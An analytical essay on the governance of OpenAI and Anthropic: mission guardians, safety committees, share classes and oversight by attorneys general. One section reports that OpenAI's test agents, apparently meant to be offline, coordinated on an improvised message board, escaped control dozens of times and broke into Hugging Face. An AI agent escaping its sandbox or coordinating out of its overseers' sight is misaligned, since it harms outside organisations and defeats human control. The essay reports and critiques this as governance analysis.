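The extent of the SSC's power before a release is less clear. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", and the memorandum required the PBC to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. A broad reading would let it stop a training run or a dangerous test. But halting a release is the only drastic measure the memorandum names, and neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority is public.

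Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had "sort of formally requested a delay" of models on two occasions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Its requests for more information before a final review had also held up other models. Kolter said that the company had not pushed back. This is better evidence of oversight in practice than most mission guardians can offer, since a committee that never delayed anything might have no effect. But the public does not know which models the SSC delayed, for how long or why, and because managers complied with its requests, nobody has seen what happens when they refuse.

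### What the attorneys general can do

The memorandum gives California's attorney general, who could already sue over neglect of the mission, several ways to learn about problems:

- Members of a Foundation board committee on mission and strategy are available to meet the office twice a year, and the PBC's senior managers every quarter.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission, a reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California.
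- It must also give notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, though the memorandum does not specify how long in advance.
- The state can hire experts to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice, at the Foundation's expense.
- The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

Jennings obtained a similar list of commitments for Delaware, including advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

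If the Foundation decided to give up control of the company, California's attorney general would have three weeks' notice to persuade it otherwise or ask a court to intervene, but could not veto the decision. That is still more protection than the public has at an ordinary Delaware PBC. The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes about the memorandum, and neither side can terminate the agreement alone. The memorandum sets no penalties for a breach, so a court would have to decide the remedy.

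Not For Private Gain expects the agreements to narrow the attorneys general's authority over the business but make their oversight more active. They can now point to specific promises as well as general charity law, which was their only basis for intervening before 2025. How well this works depends on elected officials who have many other responsibilities and an interest in keeping a large employer in the state. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay in California alongside its promises on charity and safety.

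### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation is supposed to supervise the PBC, but at first every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* says this was meant "to avoid fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit, because a separate board that knew little about the business would depend even more on what managers told it, as the directors did in November 2023.

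The drawback is that if the Foundation's board concluded that the PBC's board had neglected safety, nearly all its members would be judging their own conduct and would have to dismiss themselves. The memorandum requires these directors to take annual training on their separate duties to the two boards. The PBC's chief compliance officer provides this training with outside lawyers, so an employee of the PBC helps train the directors who supervise it. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

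Kolter's testimony about the two delays weakens that claim, but other events in the first year support Weissman's concern. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of BNY, to both boards. Both banks are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten Foundation directors then had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's own board decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's judgment.

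*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published in October 2026, reports that chief executive Sam Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman, company president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo all own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring. These interests do not prove that anyone made a bad decision, and the mission-only rule forbids directors to consider them on safety questions. But an outsider would find it hard to tell if a director broke that rule.

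### Paul Christiano's appointment

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Christiano also joined the SSC and attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

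Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation presented his appointment as evidence that its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". *OpenAI Report Card* called it the bare minimum, since nine of the eleven Foundation directors still sit on both boards. It also suggested that the appointment may have been a public relations move after the incident at Hugging Face two months earlier.

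Both descriptions could be true. Two of eleven directors cannot win a vote of the full board on their own. They should carry more weight on the SSC, which is smaller and has its own authority, although its other members all sit on the PBC's board too. Christiano also seems unlikely to reassure the company. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and asked the public to judge OpenAI by behavior that outsiders can verify.

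Some readers objected that AI developers have a history of winning over their safety critics. One pointed to a standard non-disparagement agreement that Christiano had signed when he left OpenAI in 2021 and had not mentioned publicly. Christiano responded with a detailed explanation, which the reader found reasonable, and said he owned no OpenAI equity. Another reader argued that most of the danger comes from training models and running them inside the company, so delaying a release would not prevent the worst outcomes.

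A shortage of staff may limit the SSC more than its membership does. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Under the memorandum, the PBC must provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say on what those needs are. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If he sees the Foundation this way, its board may not ask the PBC for much help with oversight.

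### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, and these were supposed to have no access to the internet. For OpenAI's governance, the important question is who knew about the problem and when. Not For Private Gain assembled this sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

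- **May:** A team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. It did not understand the significance.
- **June 27:** Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- **July 4:** Agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on July 7.
- **Mid-July:** About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own agents were responsible.
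- **July 21:** OpenAI announced what had happened.

Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it well before OpenAI noticed. So OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to stop or investigate the tests, and its leaders apparently understood the problem only after outsiders did.

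The SSC's best-defined power was of no use here because OpenAI had not released the models. A broad approval right over safety might have covered the decision to resume testing on July 7, but only if someone had told the committee about it. It is not publicly known whether anyone did. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. The rule may be the wrong basis for that criticism, because it governs what directors and SSC members may consider, and staff seem to have made the known decisions. If the warnings never reached the directors, the failure was in OpenAI's reporting system, which falls under Delaware's oversight duty. The mission-only rule would clearly apply if the SSC heard about the escaped agents and let the tests continue to protect a launch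 date.

OpenAI responded by tightening its test environments, adding monitoring and slowing model development while it overhauled its research systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI arranged this voluntarily, and the memorandum does not require it to continue.

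### California sues the Foundation and the company

California sued on the same day. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta names both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants and refers to them together as "OpenAI". The mission guardian therefore faces the same core accusations as the business it is supposed to restrain:

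- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable".
- It misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested models under strict control.
- It broke its own internal policies and put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.
- It obstructed the state's investigation.

OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

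Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which could apply to any company, rather than for breach of the memorandum. One likely reason is that the memorandum mostly specifies who makes safety decisions and what they may consider, and sets no standard for how securely OpenAI must test a model.

The state wants court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. Either way, an order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

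The complaint also raises doubts about how much the attorney general learned through the memorandum. OpenAI had promised regular meetings and "timely information about its operations", but Bonta had to issue subpoenas, which he complains produced "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Meetings may help an official ask better questions, but they did not give California reliable information about the company.

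OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He described the company's response as "extensive and transparent", citing its technical reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would continue to work with the attorney general's office. His comparison with other labs has some merit, since models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain argues, however, that OpenAI's incident was the most serious, partly because hundreds of agents coordinated and partly because the company had seen early signs of the problem and failed to fix it.

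### Musk's lawsuit and the planned share listing

Musk's lawsuit separately challenged the restructuring. After the attorneys general dropped their objections, Musk's lawyer said that they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" and promised to continue the legal fight, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). In April 2026, OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026)).

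The trial that spring left the restructuring in place, and in September the Foundation still held its Class N shares and still appointed the PBC's directors. The trial also made public facts about OpenAI's governance that the memorandum had not, including Kolter's account of the delays and Taylor's description of the Foundation.

Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that OpenAI had filed confidentially in June 2026 to list its shares. In August, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

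A listing would strengthen some controls by requiring OpenAI to disclose material risks to investors and allowing many more shareholders to sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. But it could bring in many shareholders who bought for the returns and would resent delays to a model. The Foundation could keep control through its Class N shares if the terms of the listing preserve them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the terms will do so and that the SSC's contract will also survive.

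### The Foundation's share of the gains

The restructuring also changed how much of OpenAI's financial gains goes to charity. The nonprofit gave up its claim on profits above the caps and received a much larger stake than the roughly 2% it held before.

Which arrangement is better for the public depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. OpenAI never published all the caps, but if investors and employees had reached them once the company had distributed $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would have received 2% of that $1 trillion and everything distributed afterward.

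| Total that OpenAI distributes | Nonprofit's share under the old caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.32 trillion | About $344 billion | About $344 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Whatever the level of the profit caps, the old structure would have given the nonprofit more than the new one does once profits exceeded the caps by about a third. The restructuring therefore benefits the Foundation if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, but leaves the public worse off if AGI makes OpenAI the richest company in history.

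*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the Foundation's initial stake at about $130 billion and announced that the Foundation would receive more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone. According to Not For Private Gain, the shares must rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so the milestone is about $5 trillion, not counting new shares. OpenAI has not disclosed how many additional shares the Foundation would receive.

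Issuing new shares to investors reduces the Foundation's percentage stake. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If it issued new shares for the whole amount, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3%, worth around $190 billion.

The Foundation has so far spent little of this. In March 2026 it announced that it would spend at least $1 billion, about half a percent of its stake, over the next year on life sciences, jobs, protection against the dangers of AI and support for communities. US law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be $9.5 billion. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that the rule does not apply because the Foundation, despite its name, still qualifies as a public charity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion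 OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* (2026) warns that other nonprofits can't count on a windfall from it.

The Foundation has good reasons to start spending slowly. It hired its first full-time staff only in March 2026, and most of its wealth is stock in a private company. Selling stock would also leave it with fewer votes to protect directors from removal. But Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and a charity that believed this would presumably want to spend faster.

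The stake also creates a conflict of interest. The Foundation's wealth grows with OpenAI's share price, and the additional shares reward growth within a fixed period, but its directors must ignore money when they decide whether to halt a release. The mission-only rule should stop them from considering the Foundation's financial interest, because the Foundation is a stockholder, but a director could still reason that a higher share price would pay for more medical research.

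An earlier proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have separated the two roles. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed that AI developers make a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became enormous compared with the world economy. Developers would make the promise early, when nobody knows which of them will succeed and the expected cost is small.

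If a developer promised 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output, and the world produced $120 trillion a year, the threshold would be $1.2 trillion. A developer that earned $2.2 trillion would give away $200 billion, and one that earned $1 trillion would give away nothing. A 22.3% stake entitles its owner to about $490 billion of the first company's profits and $223 billion of the second's, if the companies pay them out. The stake therefore provides more than this version of the clause at any level of profit. The clause's advantage is that its recipients need not have any power over safety, so nobody who decides on a release would gain from the payments.

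OpenAI's profit caps were a more demanding version of the same idea, and OpenAI removed them long before they could have produced a large payment. Investors would probably put the same pressure on a Windfall Clause as the profits came closer, unless someone outside the company had the legal right to enforce it and a reason to refuse to renegotiate.

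## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and founder voting share

OpenAI has a mission guardian because it began as a charity and could not easily give up that status. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in January 2021, created its guardian by choice. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company, and they elect a majority of its directors. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to list its shares on Nasdaq, under a structure that will give its seven co-founders a majority in almost every shareholder vote that the trust does not control.

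### Why Anthropic wanted a different kind of shareholder

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does them, but the general public can't. AI could do the public very great harm, and Anthropic thinks that laws and social norms have not yet adapted. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors may weigh harm to the public, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", which has votes but gains nothing from a higher share price.

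Anthropic expected the trust to intervene in rare events with extreme consequences, not in everyday decisions. In those events, the trust could make sure that leaders had an incentive to test a model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. Anthropic argues that safety and profit support each other in most decisions, because safety research needs frontier models and frontier models need revenue. This argument has some merit, but a director could use it to justify almost any profitable release.

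### The 2023 design

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021, then spent two years improving the design with outside lawyers. In 2023 it created a special class of stock, Class T, for the trust alone. As time passed or the company raised more money, the trust was to gain first one board seat out of five, then two, then three. Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. The company reasoned that a young business works best with few people involved in its decisions and needs more checks as its effects on society grow.

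*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three of the lawyers who designed the trust, describes it as a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a goal. Most trusts instead have beneficiaries, such as a donor's children, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT's trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic balances profit against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public benefit, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

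Only the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, can enforce the trust, so the public cannot sue the trustees if they fail. The company and its shareholders are the least likely to complain that the trustees have been too easy on the company. Anthropic is also not a charity, so no attorney general represents the public's interest in its mission, whereas Delaware's attorney general does so at OpenAI.

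Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable amount of work.

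Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers:

1. The trustees and the company's shareholders agree to the change.
2. The trustees and the company's directors agree to it. This route closes once the trust can elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of shareholders agrees to it, without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic calls the third route a "failsafe", and the required supermajority grows as the trust gains power. The company justifies it by saying that the trust is an experiment and that few designs like this are right the first time. But the failsafe also lets investors remove trustees whose actions they dislike, if enough investors agree.

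### Four seats out of seven

By October 2026 the trust had the right to elect four of seven directors. A pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who had elected whom, mainly from the company's certificate of incorporation:

- Holders of common stock elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president.
- Investors with preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi.
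- The trust elected Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and, apparently, Chris Liddell. Its fourth seat was empty.

The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. If the trust's directors had disagreed with the other three, the vote would have been tied, and the certificate let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, the trust was entitled to a majority of the board but did not have one. The trustees could have filled the seat on their own, so the delay is a reason to doubt how actively they use their powers.

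### Five classes of share

Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. With one vote per share, he and the other founders would have had little say once outsiders could buy stock. According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, the company asked its existing shareholders to approve a special class of shares that would give the founders control of most votes. In mid-November it still planned to list its shares that month, on the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). These terms create five classes of common stock:

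| Class | Who holds it | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| F (a single share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
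| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |

General votes cover nearly everything that goes to shareholders, including the election of the three directors the trust does not elect. The founders' 50.1% does not apply to the trust's four seats, and the trust has no vote on anything else. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing new shares cannot dilute the founders' vote.

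The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic has also called a co-founder, is not part of the group. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they can't form a majority, its votes split the same way as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide the result.

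Founder control ends once the group has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so five would have to leave. When only three are left, two can control 50.1% of the general votes. The founders may also name successors in a confidential ranked list, so shareholders cannot know who might inherit a founder's say.

Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, and together they own about 10%. If they give away 80% of their stock, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still hold a majority of the votes. With conventional ten-vote shares, they would need to own just over 9% to keep that majority. This is an extreme case of the gap between control and ownership that the G20/OECD Principles warn about, although the prospectus provides the disclosure the Principles call for.

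### Who can now overrule the trust

The employees' shares carry few rights, but they could settle a conflict between the founders and the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. For example, the employees could decide a disputed appointment to the trust. Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

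In the 2023 design, the threat to the trust came from investors, who now have much less chance of acting alone. If changing the trust took 75% of general votes (an invented figure), the founders could block any change and would need only about half of the other votes to pass one.

The trust's power does not expire, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. But the founders' 50.1% would then no longer protect the trust from investors. If the failsafe still existed, a supermajority made up entirely of public shareholders could use it.

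### Four decisions

Suppose Anthropic is the $500 billion developer from the earlier example and all four of the trust's seats are filled. The company's managers want to release a model that would earn $10 billion but has a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster.

The managers can release the model unless the board stops them. The trust's four directors can outvote the other three, and PBC law allows them to count the full $2 trillion. But if one of the four sides with the founders, the release goes ahead. Even four votes may not always be enough, because some board decisions require a supermajority, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

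The trustees cannot halt a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the board and, if it ignores them, replace the directors they appointed with people who will vote differently. Replacing directors could take weeks, while a release can take a day. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a clear advantage here because it can stop a release itself.

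The board appoints the chief executive, so the four directors elected by the trust could dismiss Amodei. He would presumably have a conflict of interest and be unable to vote. But the founders could keep him on the board, because their share elects the remaining directors. He would also remain in the group of seven founders unless its terms required him to leave.

The dispute might then go as it did at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's employees could also threaten to leave and, if Mowshowitz is right, join the founders in overruling the trust. So although the trust's directors have the legal power to dismiss Amodei, the dismissal would probably last only if much of the staff or at least some of the other founders agreed with it.

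Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs approval from the board and then from a majority of the shareholder votes. The trust's directors can block a merger on the board and the founders can block it in the shareholder vote, so neither group can sell Anthropic without the other. A buyer who bypassed the board and bought every Class A share would get 49.9% of the general votes and no influence over the trust's directors. This structure prevents the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales blame for amoral drift.

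The directors could also turn down a very high price. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis cited Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk's offer was so generous that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to run the company. A PBC's directors can consider such doubts, as the *Drakes Landing* ruling has since confirmed.

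Before the listing, Anthropic also had to notify the trust in advance if a majority of its shares was about to change hands or if it planned to transfer a sufficiently capable model. The notice of model transfers is valuable because a buyer who wanted only the technology might not need to buy the company.

A public benefit corporation normally needs a majority of votes to change its purpose. The founders could supply that majority, but at least one of the trust's directors would first have to support the board resolution. If the founders and the trust's directors both wanted the change, public shareholders could not stop them, although employees might have a say if their limited voting rights cover it.

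Trustees who allowed Anthropic to abandon its mission would arguably violate the trust's purpose. But the parties who could sue them, the company and its shareholders, would have just approved the change. OpenAI's arrangement protects the public better on this point, because California's attorney general would learn of a change in mission beforehand.

The trust is strongest when it only has to refuse a proposal, such as a sale or a new corporate purpose. It is weaker when managers can act without anyone's approval, and the most important of these decisions is whether to release a dangerous model.

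### Ben & Jerry's risk

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, as in the amoral drift argument. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that guardians may also do too much. Guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody, and a company can't pay them by results because the benefit to society is hard to define. They may therefore harm investors and defeat their own mission at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

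The risk is named after the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a separate board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

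Several US states sold their Unilever investments, an activist investor intervened, and the two sides ended up in court. Unilever's stock fell by more than a fifth in six months, according to Gioino. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, including in the territories Israel controls. The directors' attempt to stop sales they considered inconsistent with their mission had led to a permanent arrangement for those sales.

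Fried and Reiter's second case is OpenAI in November 2023. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman returned, and several researchers who cared most about safety later left. They think this is much less likely to happen at Anthropic, mainly because of the failsafe, which they call a "kill switch". In their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they predict that the threat of dismissal will deter the trustees from going too far. If it does not, investors can remove them.

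Two failures are not much evidence for this argument, and both have other explanations. OpenAI's directors had prepared badly. Ben & Jerry's directors shared power with their parent company, Unilever, which ran the operations and finances and so could work around them. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, elects a majority of the company's only board, and no parent company can reverse that board's decisions.

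A guardian is also sometimes meant to harm investors. In the example, withholding the model costs shareholders an expected $5 billion and saves society as a whole $10 billion. Fried and Reiter accept that a guardian who harms investors but advances the mission may be doing its job. From the public's point of view, only the other half of double trouble is a failure, and whether it happened at OpenAI is debatable, because the company might have been no safer if the directors had kept quiet.

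Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the kill switch also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. In the example, every shareholder who owns only Anthropic stock would want the model released, so a supermajority against cautious trustees is easy to imagine. Investors would be most tempted to use the switch in the situation for which Anthropic created the trust.

Finally, the argument dates from May 2026, before Anthropic announced the founders' share. Investors can no longer assemble a majority of general votes without the founders, let alone a supermajority. This protects the trustees from impatient investors as long as the founders support them. But it leaves the trust weakest against the founders and employees, the people it would most likely have to restrain.

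Fried is cautious about Anthropic's structure. He told Gioino that needing the agreement of the trust or its directors could "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. He also said other companies might copy the structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both left OpenAI to found AI companies, did not adopt a guardian. Competitors without a guardian can pursue whatever Anthropic turns down, which limits what any single guardian can achieve.

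### How independent are the trustees?

Trustees are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic, but they can go to work for it. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. In August he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026). Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did anything improper, but a trustee who hopes for an executive job has a financial reason to stay on good terms with the managers. Requiring trustees to wait two years before joining the company would solve most of this problem.

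The trust has also lost four of its five original members. The fifth, Neil Buddy Shah, chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. One seat was vacant. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and original trustee, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

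Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The trustees are distinguished, and Stubbs has spent years weighing difficult scientific evidence. But if managers told them that the risk of disaster was 0.2% when the safety staff believed it was 1%, it is not obvious that any of them would notice. They could ask for more information or choose directors with the necessary expertise. The directors they had in October came mostly from business. Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Narasimhan has run the drug company Novartis.

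The trust is more independent than the OpenAI Foundation in one respect, because no trustee sits on Anthropic's board, while most of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's. If Anthropic's directors neglected safety, the trustees could replace them without having to judge their own conduct.

### Terms that outsiders could not read

Anthropic described the trust in general terms in 2023 but kept the trust agreement private. In May 2026 Fried and Reiter noted that the full details of the "kill switch", which lets other shareholders override the trust, were not public. In October loops found no such provision in the certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have required the trust to choose directors in a particular way.

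These gaps mattered because a trust that 60% of shareholders can abolish is much weaker than one that can be abolished only with 90%, and for three years outsiders could not tell which kind Anthropic had. The company published a fuller account of its governance only when it filed to sell shares. The G20/OECD Principles would not have called for earlier disclosure, because they deal mainly with listed companies.

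Secrecy also made the trust less useful as an example. Anthropic presented it as an experiment, and other developers can learn from it only if they know its terms. Confidentiality is easier to justify for the trustees' discussions of particular models than for the rules on who can dismiss the trustees.

### No authority over daily management

Keeping the trustees out of daily management has advantages, since four or five part-time trustees would be bad at running a company. Anthropic said from the start that it wanted them to focus on long-range issues, but dangerous decisions do not always look like long-range issues at the time. At OpenAI in July 2026, the decision to resume testing after agents had crashed a server probably looked like a routine technical matter.

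Anthropic's trustees would hear about a decision to run a risky internal test only if managers told them or they knew to ask. They receive advance notice of major changes to the company, but there is no sign that this notice covers such tests. The board could order managers to report the tests to the trustees, and the trust could choose directors who promised to give that order.

### Seven people with half the votes

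The founders wanted this concentration of power, which makes it harder to fix. Public shareholders cannot replace a director or pass a resolution over the founders' objections. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, and his sister Daniela chairs the board. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" on Nasdaq, a status that exempts companies from some of the exchange's rules on independent directors.

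The best defense of this arrangement is that shareholder control might be worse. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic will probably spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Shareholders with real voting power might demand faster releases in response. Founders who can't be outvoted can delay a model, and they know much more about its dangers than index fund managers do.

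But they are also free to release it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". She also described Silicon Valley as a bubble in which people sincerely believe that their work is good for humanity. If she is right, the main danger is that the founders convince themselves that a risky release serves the mission. Their good intentions and indifference to money would not prevent that. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI, which may make it easier for the founders to believe that such a release is justified.

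The trust is supposed to check such mistakes. For it to work, the trustees would have to disagree with the seven founders, who know far more about AI than they do, and then persuade enough employees to take their side.

### The Public Benefit Fund and the founders' pledges

Anthropic has separated sharing its gains from overseeing safety. In October 2026 it announced a Public Benefit Fund and put 846.8 million Class N shares into it, about 5% of the company. Kahn reports that the fund will donate to philanthropic organizations and may directly support people harmed by AI, such as workers who lost their jobs to automation. Each of the seven founders has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

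Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and reports before the listing suggested a value of more than $2 trillion. Using the founders' holdings of about 240 million shares each, the two commitments would be worth roughly:

| | Share of the company | At $965 billion | At $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | $48 billion | $100 billion |
| Founders' pledges | 7.9% | $77 billion | $159 billion |
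| Total | 12.9% | $125 billion | $259 billion |

The total is a smaller share of the company than the roughly 22% of OpenAI that its Foundation owns, and most of it depends on the founders honoring their pledges. Pledges can have long or vague timetables, and the founders will choose which causes receive the money. The fund is more dependable because it already has its shares.

Neither commitment grows faster if Anthropic becomes extraordinarily rich. Under the version of the Windfall Clause described earlier, a developer that made $2.2 trillion in profit in a year would give away $200 billion. If Anthropic made the same profit and paid it all out, the fund's 5% would entitle it to $110 billion. In a year with profits of $100 billion, also fully paid out, the fund would be entitled to $5 billion, while a developer would owe nothing under the clause.

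Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust does not own a stake that rises in value with the company, so a trustee deciding whether to replace a reckless director has no endowment to protect. The fund would gain from a profitable release but cannot press for one, because its shares carry no votes.

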